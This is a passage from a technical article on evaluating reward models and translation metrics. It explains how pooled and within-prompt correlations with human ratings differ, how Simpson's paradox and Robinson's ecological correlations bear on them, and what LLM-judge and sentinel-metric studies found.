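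Terms containing "segment" can also be confusing. A segment is a source text to translate, usually a sentence. "Segment-level correlation" covers all three basic designs, because their data points are single translations, but "segment-wise" refers only to the within-prompt design. "System grouping" means correlating individual scores within each system, whereas "system level" means correlating the systems' averages.

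If a paper reports only "segment-level Pearson", readers can't tell which grouping it used, and Gao and colleagues note that some studies don't describe their grouping clearly. They ranked 32 automatic metrics on SummEval using 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. No two combinations gave the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did.

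### How grouping changed at WMT

The designs have a longer history in machine translation, where the yearly conference WMT runs a competition between automatic metrics. In its early editions, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. Perrella and colleagues recount that the organisers measured correlation only on pairs from these rankings, and so never compared translations of different sentences. Preference data for reward models have the same limitation, since they only compare responses to the same prompt.

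WMT later switched to rating translations individually. Annotators first scored each translation from 0 to 100. In later years they marked its errors, and the organisers calculated a score from those. The organisers could now compare any two translations, including translations of different source sentences, but it was unclear whether they should make such comparisons.

For the 2021 competition, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) collected their own expert ratings of translated news and TED talks. They pooled all translations, arguing that the other groupings would give only a partial view. In 2022 the organisers used all three groupings, and in 2023 they returned to pooling for Pearson's coefficient. The 2023 competition also included a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. According to DiIanni and Deutsch, WMT has only ever computed this accuracy within segments,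 where offsets cannot change it. The final ranking of metrics in 2023 therefore combined it with the pooled Pearson coefficient, which offsets can change.

Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by source before computing segment-level correlations. Pooling uses far more pairs of translations, which could make it better at telling metrics apart, but the evidence on this is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that pooling told metrics apart best across 30 evaluation sets, with the within-prompt design second. But on all six data sets in the later study by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, the within-prompt Pearson correlation showed significant differences between more pairs of metrics than the pooled one did. For English to German, it separated 421 of 465 pairs, compared with 365 for pooling. Pooling can also separate two metrics only because their offsets differ, even if they order translations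 of the same sentence equally well.

### Offsets, rescaling and monotone transformations

DiIanni and Deutsch tested the effect of offsets by adding a random constant to all the scores for each segment. Of the four measures they compared, only the pooled Pearson correlation changed. The within-prompt Pearson correlation, the within-prompt pairwise accuracy and Pairwise Difference Pearson stayed the same.

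Rescaling affects more of the designs than offsets do. Suppose the reward model without offsets multiplies its scores for prompt 1 by 10, making them 10, 20 and 30. The order within each prompt stays the same, so the averaged within-prompt correlation is still +1. Pooled Spearman falls to −0.35, because the responses to prompt 1 now have the three highest scores. Centring does not fully solve this problem, because the centred scores for prompt 1 are −10, 0 and 10, compared with −1, 0 and 1 for the other prompts. This lowers both the centred Pearson correlation and Pairwise Difference Pearson to 0.69.

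The system-level correlation remains +1 in this case, since system C is best and system A worst on every prompt. But suppose that one system beats another by 3 points on one prompt and loses by 2 on a second, so it has the higher average. If the reward model doubles its scores for the second prompt, the loss becomes 4 points and the other system has the higher average.

Applying the same increasing transformation to all scores keeps their order, so rank correlations on the raw scores don't change, whether the scores are pooled or grouped by prompt or by system. The transformation can change the sizes of the differences between scores, and so the Pearson correlation. For example, squaring all nine scores of the model without offsets lowers the centred Pearson correlation to 0.90. A transformation can also change the order of system averages. A system with scores of 1 and 9 has a higher average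 than one with scores of 4 and 4, but a lower average after taking natural logarithms (1.10 compared with 1.39).

The order of the steps therefore matters. Ranking the scores within each prompt before pooling them removes both offsets and differences in scale. If there are no ties and every prompt has the same number of responses, the Pearson correlation of these pooled ranks equals the average within-prompt Spearman correlation.

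In the table below, the system-level row assumes a balanced design.

| Design | Per-prompt offsets | Per-prompt rescaling | One increasing transformation of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, rank coefficient | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Pooled, Pearson | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Averaged within prompts, rank coefficient | Same | Same | Same |
| Averaged within prompts, Pearson | Same | Same | Can change |
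| Group-by-system, rank coefficient | Can change | Can change | Same |
| System-level, any coefficient | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Pooled after centring, any coefficient | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson | Same | Can change | Can change |

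## How a pooled correlation mixes differences within and between prompts

A pooled Pearson correlation is exactly the sum of two parts, one from differences within prompts and one from differences between them. The first part shows how much of a reported correlation of 0.5 comes from distinguishing better from worse responses to the same prompt.

### The formula for Pearson's coefficient

Split each score into two parts, $s_{ij} = a_i + e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is the average score for prompt i and $e_{ij}$ is how far response j lies above or below that average. Split the ratings in the same way, $h_{ij} = b_i + f_{ij}$. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero. When one multiplies out the covariance (the numerator of Pearson's r, divided by the number of responses), the products of an average and a deviation therefore cancel:

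$$\operatorname{cov}(s,h) = \operatorname{cov}(a,b) + \operatorname{cov}(e,f)$$

The variances split in the same way, so $\operatorname{var}(s) = \operatorname{var}(a) + \operatorname{var}(e)$. Let $p_s = \operatorname{var}(a)/\operatorname{var}(s)$ be the fraction of the score variance that lies between prompts, and $p_h$ the same fraction for the ratings. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so dividing by the standard deviations of s and h gives

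$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}} \sqrt{p_s\, p_h} \; + \; r_{\text{within}} \sqrt{(1-p_s)(1-p_h)}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average ratings, and $r_{\text{within}}$, the centred correlation of the previous section, is the correlation between the deviations from those averages.

Models A and B from the first example provide a check. Their scores and the human ratings all run from 1 to 9 without ties, so every value is its own rank, and Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are equal. The fraction between prompts is 0.9 for each model's scores and for the human ratings. Model A orders the responses to each prompt perfectly, but its prompt averages of 5, 2 and 8 correlate at only 0.5 with the human averages of 2, 5 and 8. Its pooled correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Model B has the right averages but reverses the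 order within every prompt, so its pooled correlation is 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.80. With fractions this high, going from a completely reversed order within prompts to a perfect one adds only 0.2 to the pooled correlation.

One can also use the formula backwards, to find which within-prompt correlations are compatible with a pooled correlation of 0.5. If both fractions are 0.8, any within-prompt correlation is possible, from −1 (with a between-prompt correlation of 0.875) to +1 (with a between-prompt correlation of 0.375). If both fractions are 0.5, the two correlations must add up to 1, so the within-prompt correlation lies between 0 and 1. Landesberg states more generally that, in best-of-n sampling, any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of success, from random choice to perfect choice.

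### Assumptions, and two meanings of "share"

The formula follows from algebra alone for any table with the same number of responses to each prompt. If the numbers differ, each prompt's average has to count once per response. Conclusions about prompts and responses beyond the table require assumptions. In *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024) derive the same equation for clustered data in general, such as repeated measurements of the same patient. They assume that the cluster averages are independent of the deviations, and that the variances and the covariance of the deviations are the same in every cluster.

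Reward models can easily violate the second assumption, because Bradley-Terry training tends to spread scores more widely on prompts where annotators agree. The formula still holds for the table, but $r_{\text{within}}$ then gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, so it may differ from the average of the per-prompt correlations.

The fraction $p_s$ is also not quite the between-prompt share defined earlier, which was an intraclass correlation. Even if prompts had no effect on scores at all, the averages of a few responses would differ by chance. With many prompts and n responses to each, an intraclass correlation of $\rho_I$ corresponds to a fraction of about

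$$p = \rho_I + \frac{1-\rho_I}{n}$$

When there is no prompt effect, p is therefore 0.25 with four responses per prompt and 0.50 with two. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data*, explain that p and the intraclass correlation agree only for infinitely large clusters. They add that p can't be negative, whereas the intraclass correlation can fall to −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for four responses.

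The formula works with either measure, provided one uses the matching between-prompt correlation. Suppose prompts have no effect, each has two responses, and scores and ratings correlate at 0.6. Each prompt's average score and average rating also correlate at 0.6, because they describe the same responses. With fractions of 0.5, the pooled correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. With intraclass correlations of 0, the first term disappears and the second is 1 × 0.6, which gives the same result. Someone who looked only at the 0.6 between averages might wrongly conclude that the reward model predicts which prompts tend to get better responses.

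In reward model evaluation, the table usually contains a small sample of the responses a language model could write, so the intraclass version describes the underlying situation better. The cases below use it unless they refer to a specific small table.

### Weaker, stronger or negative

Suppose first that the reward model's prompt levels have nothing to do with human ratings. The between-prompt correlation is then 0, and only the second term remains. If the human ratings also have no between-prompt share, this leaves

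$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{within}} \sqrt{1-p_s}$$

The six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured on HelpSteer2 had between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while the share for human ratings was about zero. Under the formula, their pooled Pearson correlations would be between 0.81 and 0.60 times their within-prompt correlations. A within-prompt correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.41 for the model with the smallest share and as 0.30 for the one with the largest. (These figures are arithmetic from the shares, not measured correlations.)

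The offsets act like measurement error in the scores. They add variance but no covariance with the ratings, so the denominator of the correlation grows while the numerator stays the same. If the offsets have the same variance as the original scores, the pooled correlation falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its previous value. Collecting more responses to each prompt doesn't help, because they all get the same offset.

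Some offsets reduce the between-prompt share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding an offset $c$ to a model with prompt effect $a$ changes the between-prompt variance from $\sigma_a^2$ to $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(a,c)$. The share can therefore shrink when the offset is low where the prompt effect is high, and it falls to zero if the offset cancels the prompt effect completely.

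The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt one when scores and ratings vary between prompts in similar ways. Some prompts are so difficult that every system answers them badly, and a reward model may score these answers low, as people do. If differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in both scores and ratings, and the correlation is 0.9 between prompts and 0.2 within them, then the pooled correlation is 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. The agreement about prompts is real and useful for filtering a data set, but it doesn't help best-of-n sampling.

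Shared levels can also come from the way the data were collected. Tu, Li and Shepherd analysed questionnaires from 1,073 couples living with HIV at 24 clinics in Mozambique. The rank correlations between partners' scores for depression, knowledge of HIV and stigma were 0.70 to 0.77 overall, but 0.43 to 0.52 within clinics. Tu and colleagues suggest that the participants may have differed between clinics, or staff may have administered the questionnaires differently. An annotator who rates all the responses to some prompts more strictly could have the same effect on human ratings, but this would inflate a reward model's correlation only if the model's scores followed the same pattern.

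Finally, prompts with high ratings can get low scores. The reward model with offsets of 20, 10 and 0 in the previous section is an extreme case, with a between-prompt correlation of −1 and a within-prompt correlation of +1. Differences between prompts account for 0.98 of the variance in scores and 0.90 of the variance in ratings. The between-prompt term is therefore −0.94 and the within-prompt term is +0.04, which makes the pooled Pearson correlation −0.89.

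If the order within prompts is only moderately good, a milder negative correlation between prompts is enough to make the pooled correlation negative. With both shares at 0.5, this happens whenever the between-prompt correlation is further below zero than the within-prompt correlation is above it. For example, a between-prompt correlation of −0.6 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 give a pooled correlation of −0.1. On HelpSteer, however, the prompts' average scores and average ratings correlated positively, at 0.40 to 0.58, for the scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. So although the formula allows strongly opposed levels, they are not a common finding.

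### Spearman's coefficient

The simplest way to split Spearman's coefficient is to rank all the responses in the pool and put those ranks into the formula above. The split is exact, as in the check with models A and B, but its two correlations are slightly unfamiliar. One compares the prompts' average pool ranks, and the other compares how far each response's pool rank lies from its prompt's average.

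Tu, Li and Shepherd replace them with ordinary rank correlations. They take the Spearman correlation between the prompts' medians as $\rho_{\text{between}}$. For $\rho_{\text{within}}$, they rank each response only among the responses to the same prompt and correlate these ranks. The weights use the rank intraclass correlation q, which is the correlation between the pool ranks of two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt:

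$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} \approx \rho_{\text{between}} \sqrt{q_s\, q_h} \; + \; \rho_{\text{within}} \sqrt{(1-q_s)(1-q_h)}$$

This version applies when each prompt has many possible responses. If each has only a few, $q_s$ becomes $q_s - D_s$ and $q_h$ becomes $q_h - D_h$. D is the covariance within a prompt between the pool ranks of two different responses, averaged over prompts and divided by the variance of all pool ranks. It is negative because, in a small group, if one response lies above the prompt's average, the others must on average lie below it. For example, if each prompt has exactly four possible responses and half of the rank variance lies within prompts, q is 0.33 and D is −0.17, so q − D is 0.5, the fraction of rank variance between prompts.

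The formula is approximate because two responses ranked next to each other within a prompt may have only a few other responses between them in the pool, or hundreds, depending on how close their values are. Tu, Li and Shepherd have no general proof that the ordinary correlations can replace the exact terms, and rely on simulations. In their simulated normal data, both rank intraclass correlations were 0.48. With correlations of 0.79 between clusters and 0.68 within them, the formula gives 0.73, which matches the true pooled value. With 0 between and 0.79 within, it gives 0.41 instead of the true 0.38. With 0.79 between and −0.68 within, it gives 0.03 instead of 0.05.

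The formula also came close on medical data. Tu and colleagues analyzed repeated counts of two kinds of white blood cell in 325 women. They estimated a rank correlation of 0.24 between women and 0.53 within women, with rank intraclass correlations of 0.77 and 0.76 for the two counts. From these values, the formula gives an overall correlation of 0.31, and the measured value was 0.29. The overall correlation was much closer to the between-women correlation because most of the variation was between women.

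Typical ratings of language-model responses are harder to handle. HelpSteer's ratings, for example, run from 0 to 4 and so have only five categories. When Tu, Li and Shepherd divided their simulated data into five or ten ordered categories and used the formula to work back to the between-cluster correlation, the result was biased if that correlation was high. They suspect that the approximation caused the bias, which shrank as the number of categories grew. Their estimates of the between-cluster correlation were also biased when the between- and within-cluster correlations were strong and had opposite signs. With four responses per prompt, the median is also a noisy measure of the prompt's level, so applying the exact formula to the pool ranks is usually safer.

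### Kendall's coefficient

For Kendall's coefficient, one can count pairs instead. Without ties, the pooled figure is a weighted average of the coefficient for same-prompt pairs and the coefficient for all other pairs:

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\tau_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,\tau_{\text{different}}, \qquad w = \frac{N-1}{MN-1}$$

With three prompts and three responses to each, w is 2/8 = 0.25 for both models. Model A gets all the same-prompt pairs right and has a coefficient of 1/3 on the others, so its pooled τ is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. Model B gets all the same-prompt pairs wrong and all the others right, so its pooled τ is also −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5.

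With 500 prompts and four responses to each, w is only 3/1999, or 0.15%. If a reward model went from ordering every same-prompt pair correctly to ordering every one incorrectly, and the other pairs stayed the same, its pooled τ would fall by just 0.003, which is too small a change to detect in practice.

The quality of individual responses affects more of the pooled figure than the 0.15% of pairs that share a prompt. When two responses answer different prompts, the difference between their scores is the difference between the prompts' levels plus the difference between the responses' deviations from those levels. If prompts hardly differ in level, the deviations decide most of these comparisons, so a reward model that judges responses well will also order most of these pairs correctly. The pooled τ therefore depends very little on same-prompt comparisons, as the pair count shows, but how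 strongly prompt levels dominate the other comparisons has to be read from the variance shares.

### GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's study, a single-author preprint from March 2026, measured all the main quantities in the Pearson formula. Each of its 5,000 prompts had five responses. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The fifth was deliberately bad, and the main analysis left it out. GPT-5 graded one response at a time, without giving an explanation.

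| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson correlation | 0.47 | |
| Within-prompt Pearson correlation (centred) | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Average Kendall's τ_b per prompt | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| Untied same-prompt pairs in the right order | 67.6% | 66.3% to 68.9% |
| Best response chosen | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Possible gain over random choice achieved | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |

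Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt term of the formula is therefore 0.267 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06. The remaining 0.41 of the pooled 0.47 comes from agreement on differences between prompts, which implies a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Landesberg does not report this split, which is calculated here from his figures. If the 74% and 81% are raw fractions rather than intraclass correlations, correcting them for four responses per prompt would raise the within-prompt part to about 0.08, still a small part of the total.

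A judge that agreed with the reference scores on differences between prompts as well as GPT-5 did would have a pooled correlation of about 0.41 even if it graded the responses to each prompt at random. If its within-prompt correlation were perfect, its pooled correlation would be only 0.63.

The choice of responses contributed to this. Three of the four came from the same language model, so they probably differed little in quality, and most of the variance was between prompts. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers that were correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, a much smaller gap, as expected from the formula.

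GPT-5's prompt averages also differ from the arbitrary offsets of Bradley-Terry training, because a judge that grades on a fixed scale should give low scores to all the responses to a prompt if they are all poor. The study is therefore good evidence that shared prompt levels can inflate a pooled correlation, but it doesn't show how much arbitrary offsets weaken one.

### Whose judgement the reference scores represent

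Landesberg describes the stored reference scores as proxies for true quality but doesn't say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), an earlier paper with a very similar data set, used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five ways of generating responses, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Its reference scores came from the same version of GPT-5 that served as the judge in the later study. If that study's stored scores also came from GPT-5, the correlation of 0.47 measures agreement between two sets of model-generated scores rather than agreement with people.

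GPT-5's weak agreement with the reference scores would then be odd, because GPT-5.2 had a pooled correlation of 0.87 with them on a sample of 500 prompts. In a pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the possible gain from best-of-four selection when it graded responses one at a time, compared with 21.0% in the main study. The pilot was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The main study's figures are therefore more useful as an example of how a correlation of 0.47 can split into within-prompt and between-prompt parts than as an estimate of how well GPT-5 judges responses.

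### Ties and easy candidates

GPT-5 gave the same score to 66.5% of the same-prompt pairs, but only 16.1% of these pairs tied on the reference scores. In 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest score, so the final choice was partly random. If there were no ties, and scores and quality were normally distributed, a response whose score was z standard deviations above average would have an expected quality $r_{\text{within}} \times z$ standard deviations above average. The judge's share of the possible gain would then equal its within-prompt correlation, so a correlation of 0.27 would yield 27% of the gain. The actual share was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and departures from the normal distribution.

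GPT-5 could often tell which response was better even when it had given both the same grade. Landesberg also showed it 7,000 pairs of responses side by side and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and GPT-5's choices achieved 61.2% of the possible gain from choosing between two responses, up from 21.1%. Among the 3,662 pairs that had tied in separate grading although their reference scores differed, GPT-5 now named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. A correlation computed from the separate grades, whether pooled or within prompts, can't measure this ability.

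Direct comparison was less successful with four candidates. Across 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain when it compared all six pairs of responses to each prompt, and 26.2% when it graded the four responses separately. In the pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate grading.

In another test, Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses to the evaluation. The pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 with the same judge. GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that included one of these responses, which raised its overall success on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%. The share of the possible gain that it achieved rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. With other mixtures of easy and hard pairs, the pooled correlation reached 0.89.

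Unlike the inflation caused by shared prompt levels, this inflation remains when responses are compared only with others to the same prompt. Adding a bad response to every prompt increases the variance within prompts, and the judge's score and the reference score are both low for that response, so the within-prompt correlation rises too. That correlation is therefore informative about best-of-n sampling only if the candidates in the test are about as similar to each other as those the reward model will have to choose between.

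### Five more judges, and the effect of calibration

Landesberg ran five other judges on a common sample of 500 prompts, leaving out a few prompts with missing scores.

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
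| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt one for every judge. But it ranked the five judges in exactly the order of their success at selection, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to establish which figure predicts selection better. The argument for the within-prompt figure is that prompt levels can't affect a choice between responses to the same prompt.

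Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't determine how well selection works. In a separate test that used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, slightly higher than GPT-5's in the main study, but achieved only 2% of the possible gain.

Landesberg then calibrated the five judges' scores with isotonic regression, which finds the increasing step function that best predicts the reference scores. The pooled Pearson correlation rose by about 23% of its previous value on average, and the within-prompt correlation by about 10%. The share of the possible gain achieved barely changed (−0.3 percentage points).

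An increasing function can make the scores' relation to the reference scores more linear and change the fraction of variance that lies between prompts. But it keeps the order of the responses, except for new ties where the function is flat, so pooled rank correlations would have changed little, if at all.

A calibration can change the order of the responses only if it uses information besides the score. When Landesberg added response length, the pooled correlation rose by 38% and the achieved gain by 2.6 points, because length broke many ties. However, the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points, so the new order was often wrong.

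## When pooling reverses the ranking of reward models

The ranking of two reward models can reverse when a developer switches from the within-prompt correlation to the pooled one. In the table below, the model with offsets, taken from the nine-score example, adds 20, 10 and 0 to the human ratings. The reversed model has the same scores as model B in the first example, which have the right average for each prompt but the wrong order within it.

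| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Same-prompt pairs in the right order | Pooled Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | | |
| Model with offsets | 21, 22, 23 | 14, 15, 16 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 of 9 | −0.8 |
| Reversed model | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 7 | 0 of 9 | +0.8 |

A developer using the pooled figure would choose the reversed model. In best-of-three sampling, its picks would average a rating of 4, compared with 6 for the model with offsets and 5 for random choice. But if the task were to keep three of the nine responses, the reversed model would keep those rated 7, 8 and 9, and the model with offsets would keep those rated 1, 2 and 3. A model with higher pairwise accuracy can therefore be worse for filtering.

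### Simpson's patients and playing cards

Statisticians call this disagreement Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, Simpson (1951) used an invented medical example that can be read as a study of 52 patients.

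| | Untreated patients who survived | Treated patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Women | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Everyone | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

In Simpson's example, the treatment is associated with higher survival among men and among women, but not in the two groups combined. Women survive less often than men, and they make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but 5 of the 12 untreated ones. Pooling removes the association but does not reverse it, so the nine-score example is a stronger case than Simpson's.

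Simpson had first used the same figures to describe a pack of 52 cards, some of which a baby had dirtied while playing with them. In both the dirty group and the clean group, a red card is slightly more likely than a black one to be a plain card rather than a king, queen or knave, but in the whole pack there is no difference. Simpson thought the combined table was the sensible one for the cards, but that one could hardly reject a treatment that helps both men and women. So we can't tell from the numbers alone whether to pool.

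With reward models, the prompt corresponds to the patient's sex, the score to the treatment and the human rating to survival. The encyclopedia also gives an even closer example, which uses continuous data. Several people each take an IQ test repeatedly after drinking different amounts of coffee. Coffee slightly lowers each person's results, but people with more education drink more of it and do better on the test, so coffee appears to improve performance when all the measurements are pooled. Each person corresponds to a prompt and each test to a response. As with the reversed model, the association is negative within each group and positive overall.

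In such studies, it is often hard to find the right variable to hold fixed. An analyst might not know the participants' education, or might have reasons not to divide the data by it. But a developer testing a reward model always knows which prompt a response belongs to, and whether to compare responses across prompts depends on the model's intended use.

The differences between groups also arise differently in the two cases. In the coffee example, education is a confounder, a variable that influences both of the quantities being correlated. Its effects are facts about the people studied, so a second study of similar people should find them again. A reward model trained on same-prompt preferences, however, can give each prompt an arbitrary score level. Another training run might reverse these levels without changing the loss, and the pooled correlation could then change sign even though the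 prompts and responses were the same.

### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists faced a related problem when they had data on places but wanted to learn about people. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the term ecological correlation for a correlation whose data points are groups of people. Across nine regions in the 1930 US census, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

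For immigrants, the individual and regional correlations even had opposite signs. People born abroad were more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). Robinson concluded that ecological correlations can't replace individual ones.

Robinson's ecological correlation corresponds to the correlation between prompts' average scores and average ratings. His equation linking it to the individual correlation can be rearranged to split the pooled correlation into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. However, Robinson wanted the correlation over all individuals, wherever they lived, which corresponds to the pooled correlation. The developer already has the individual scores, but a correlation over all of them still includes the between-prompt part.

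Robinson's figures for immigrants contradict his further claim that a correlation is never larger within areas than in the whole population. By his own equation, an individual correlation of 0.118 and an ecological correlation of −0.619 can both hold only if the average correlation within regions is above 0.118. Similarly, if a reward model's average scores per prompt are negatively correlated with the average human ratings, its pooled correlation understates how well it orders responses to the same prompt.

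### When a reversal is possible

According to the encyclopedia, Simpson's paradox can reverse an association only if the grouping variable is related to both of the other variables. A clinical trial can therefore rule out a reversal by treating the same proportion of men and women. Similarly, a pooled Pearson correlation can reverse the within-prompt one only if the average score and the average human rating both differ between prompts. If either average is the same for every prompt, the between-prompt term is zero and the pooled correlation has the same sign as the within-prompt one.

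A developer can't assign scores the way a doctor assigns treatments, but can subtract each prompt's average from the scores afterwards. It is enough to do this for the scores and leave the ratings as they are. With $e$ for the centred scores, $h$ for the raw ratings and $p_h$ for the fraction of rating variance between prompts,

$$\operatorname{corr}(e, h) = r_{\text{within}} \sqrt{1-p_h}$$

The factor $\sqrt{1-p_h}$ depends only on the ratings, so it is the same for every reward model tested on them. The models' ranking is therefore the same as with the centred correlation.

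Pooling can reverse the ranking of two reward models even if the human ratings don't differ by prompt. Suppose that people rate the three responses to each of three prompts 1, 2 and 3. One reward model adds 20 to every rating for the first prompt, 10 for the second and 0 for the third. Its pooled Spearman correlation is 0.32 and its pooled Pearson correlation is 0.10. A second model adds no offsets but swaps the top two responses, so it scores the responses to every prompt 1, 3 and 2. Both of its pooled correlations are 0.50. The pooled correlations therefore rank the second model higher, although it always picks the second-best response and the first model always picks the best.

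The between-prompt shares measured on HelpSteer2, about zero for the human ratings and 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models, leave room for such a swap. If one model had the highest share and a within-prompt correlation of 0.60, its pooled correlation would be 0.36. A model with the lowest share would overtake it with a within-prompt correlation of only 0.45. (The within-prompt correlations here are invented.)

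Offsets unrelated to the ratings have this shrinking effect on average, but in a particular test set they can line up with the ratings by chance. In a test set of 378 prompts with four responses each, where the ratings have no real differences between prompts and the offsets account for half the score variance, this chance agreement would typically move the pooled correlation by about 0.02. It therefore matters mainly when two models' correlations are close.

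On HelpSteer, human ratings do differ by prompt, so pooling could in principle change the sign of a correlation. With four responses per prompt, the human share of 0.26 and the highest score share of 0.65 correspond to raw fractions of about 0.45 and 0.74. At those fractions, a reward model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 would have a negative pooled correlation only if the prompts' average scores and average ratings correlated below −0.20. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that these averages correlated between 0.40 and 0.58.

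That range is still wide enough to change a ranking. With the same two fractions, a model with a correlation of 0.58 between prompts and 0.30 within them would have a pooled correlation of 0.45, slightly higher than that of a model with 0.40 between prompts and 0.55 within them. In real models, the two correlations are unlikely to vary so independently, because a model that judges single responses better also tends to get the averages of four responses right. Still, reversing the order of two models requires much less than changing the sign of a correlation.

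### Metrics that never see the translation

Machine translation offers a direct test of how high a pooled correlation can rise without any ability to compare responses. Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics that lack information needed to judge a translation. One takes only the source text as input, and another takes only the reference, a human translation that many metrics use for comparison. Neither uses the translation being scored, so each gives the same score to every translation of a sentence. The third takes only the translation, so it can measure fluency but not whether the meaning is right.

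All three use the same multilingual language model and were trained to minimise the squared error between their scores and human scores from 2017 to 2022. Perrella and colleagues recalculated the rankings of the 2023 WMT competition with the sentinels included. The ranks below are for Pearson correlations on Chinese-to-English translation. Metrics that do not differ significantly share a rank, so the worst rank is 24 for the pooled correlation and 14 for the within-prompt one.

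| Metric | Pooled | Group-by-system | Within-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |

A metric that does not take the translation as input thus outranks COMET, a widely used learned metric, unless translations are grouped by source. It also outranks GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors and shares first place in the within-prompt ranking. This is the special case of Simpson's paradox in which the combined data show an association that is absent within every group. The encyclopedia names it after the statistician George Udny Yule.

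The source-only sentinel can do so well because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that penalises translations with many named entities. If sentences with many names usually lead to more mistakes, the penalty raises the metric's pooled correlation, even though the names don't make any particular translation worse. Translations of the same sentence should contain the same names, so the penalty doesn't help to rank translations within a prompt.

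They suspect that leading metrics rely on similar cues. XCOMET-Ensemble had a pooled correlation of 0.750 with the source-only sentinel, but only 0.650 with human scores. For MetricX-23, the figures were 0.690 and 0.625. Because the sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score, the square of its correlation with another metric can't exceed the fraction of that metric's variance that lies between sources. So at least 56% of XCOMET-Ensemble's variance and 48% of MetricX-23's lies between sources, similar to the shares for reward models on HelpSteer.

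A metric that judged every translation correctly would also correlate with the sentinel, because human scores do. But the sentinel correlates less strongly with human scores than with MetricX-23 (0.625), so both metrics follow the source more closely than the human scores do. Some of this gap may come from errors in the human scores, and some from the similar design and training data of the metrics and the sentinels, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge.

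They also plotted scores against length. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations of over 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators rated many of them perfect or nearly so. Human scores also fell with length on average, so penalizing length would give many individual translations the wrong score but still raise the pooled correlation.

### Reversals among real metrics

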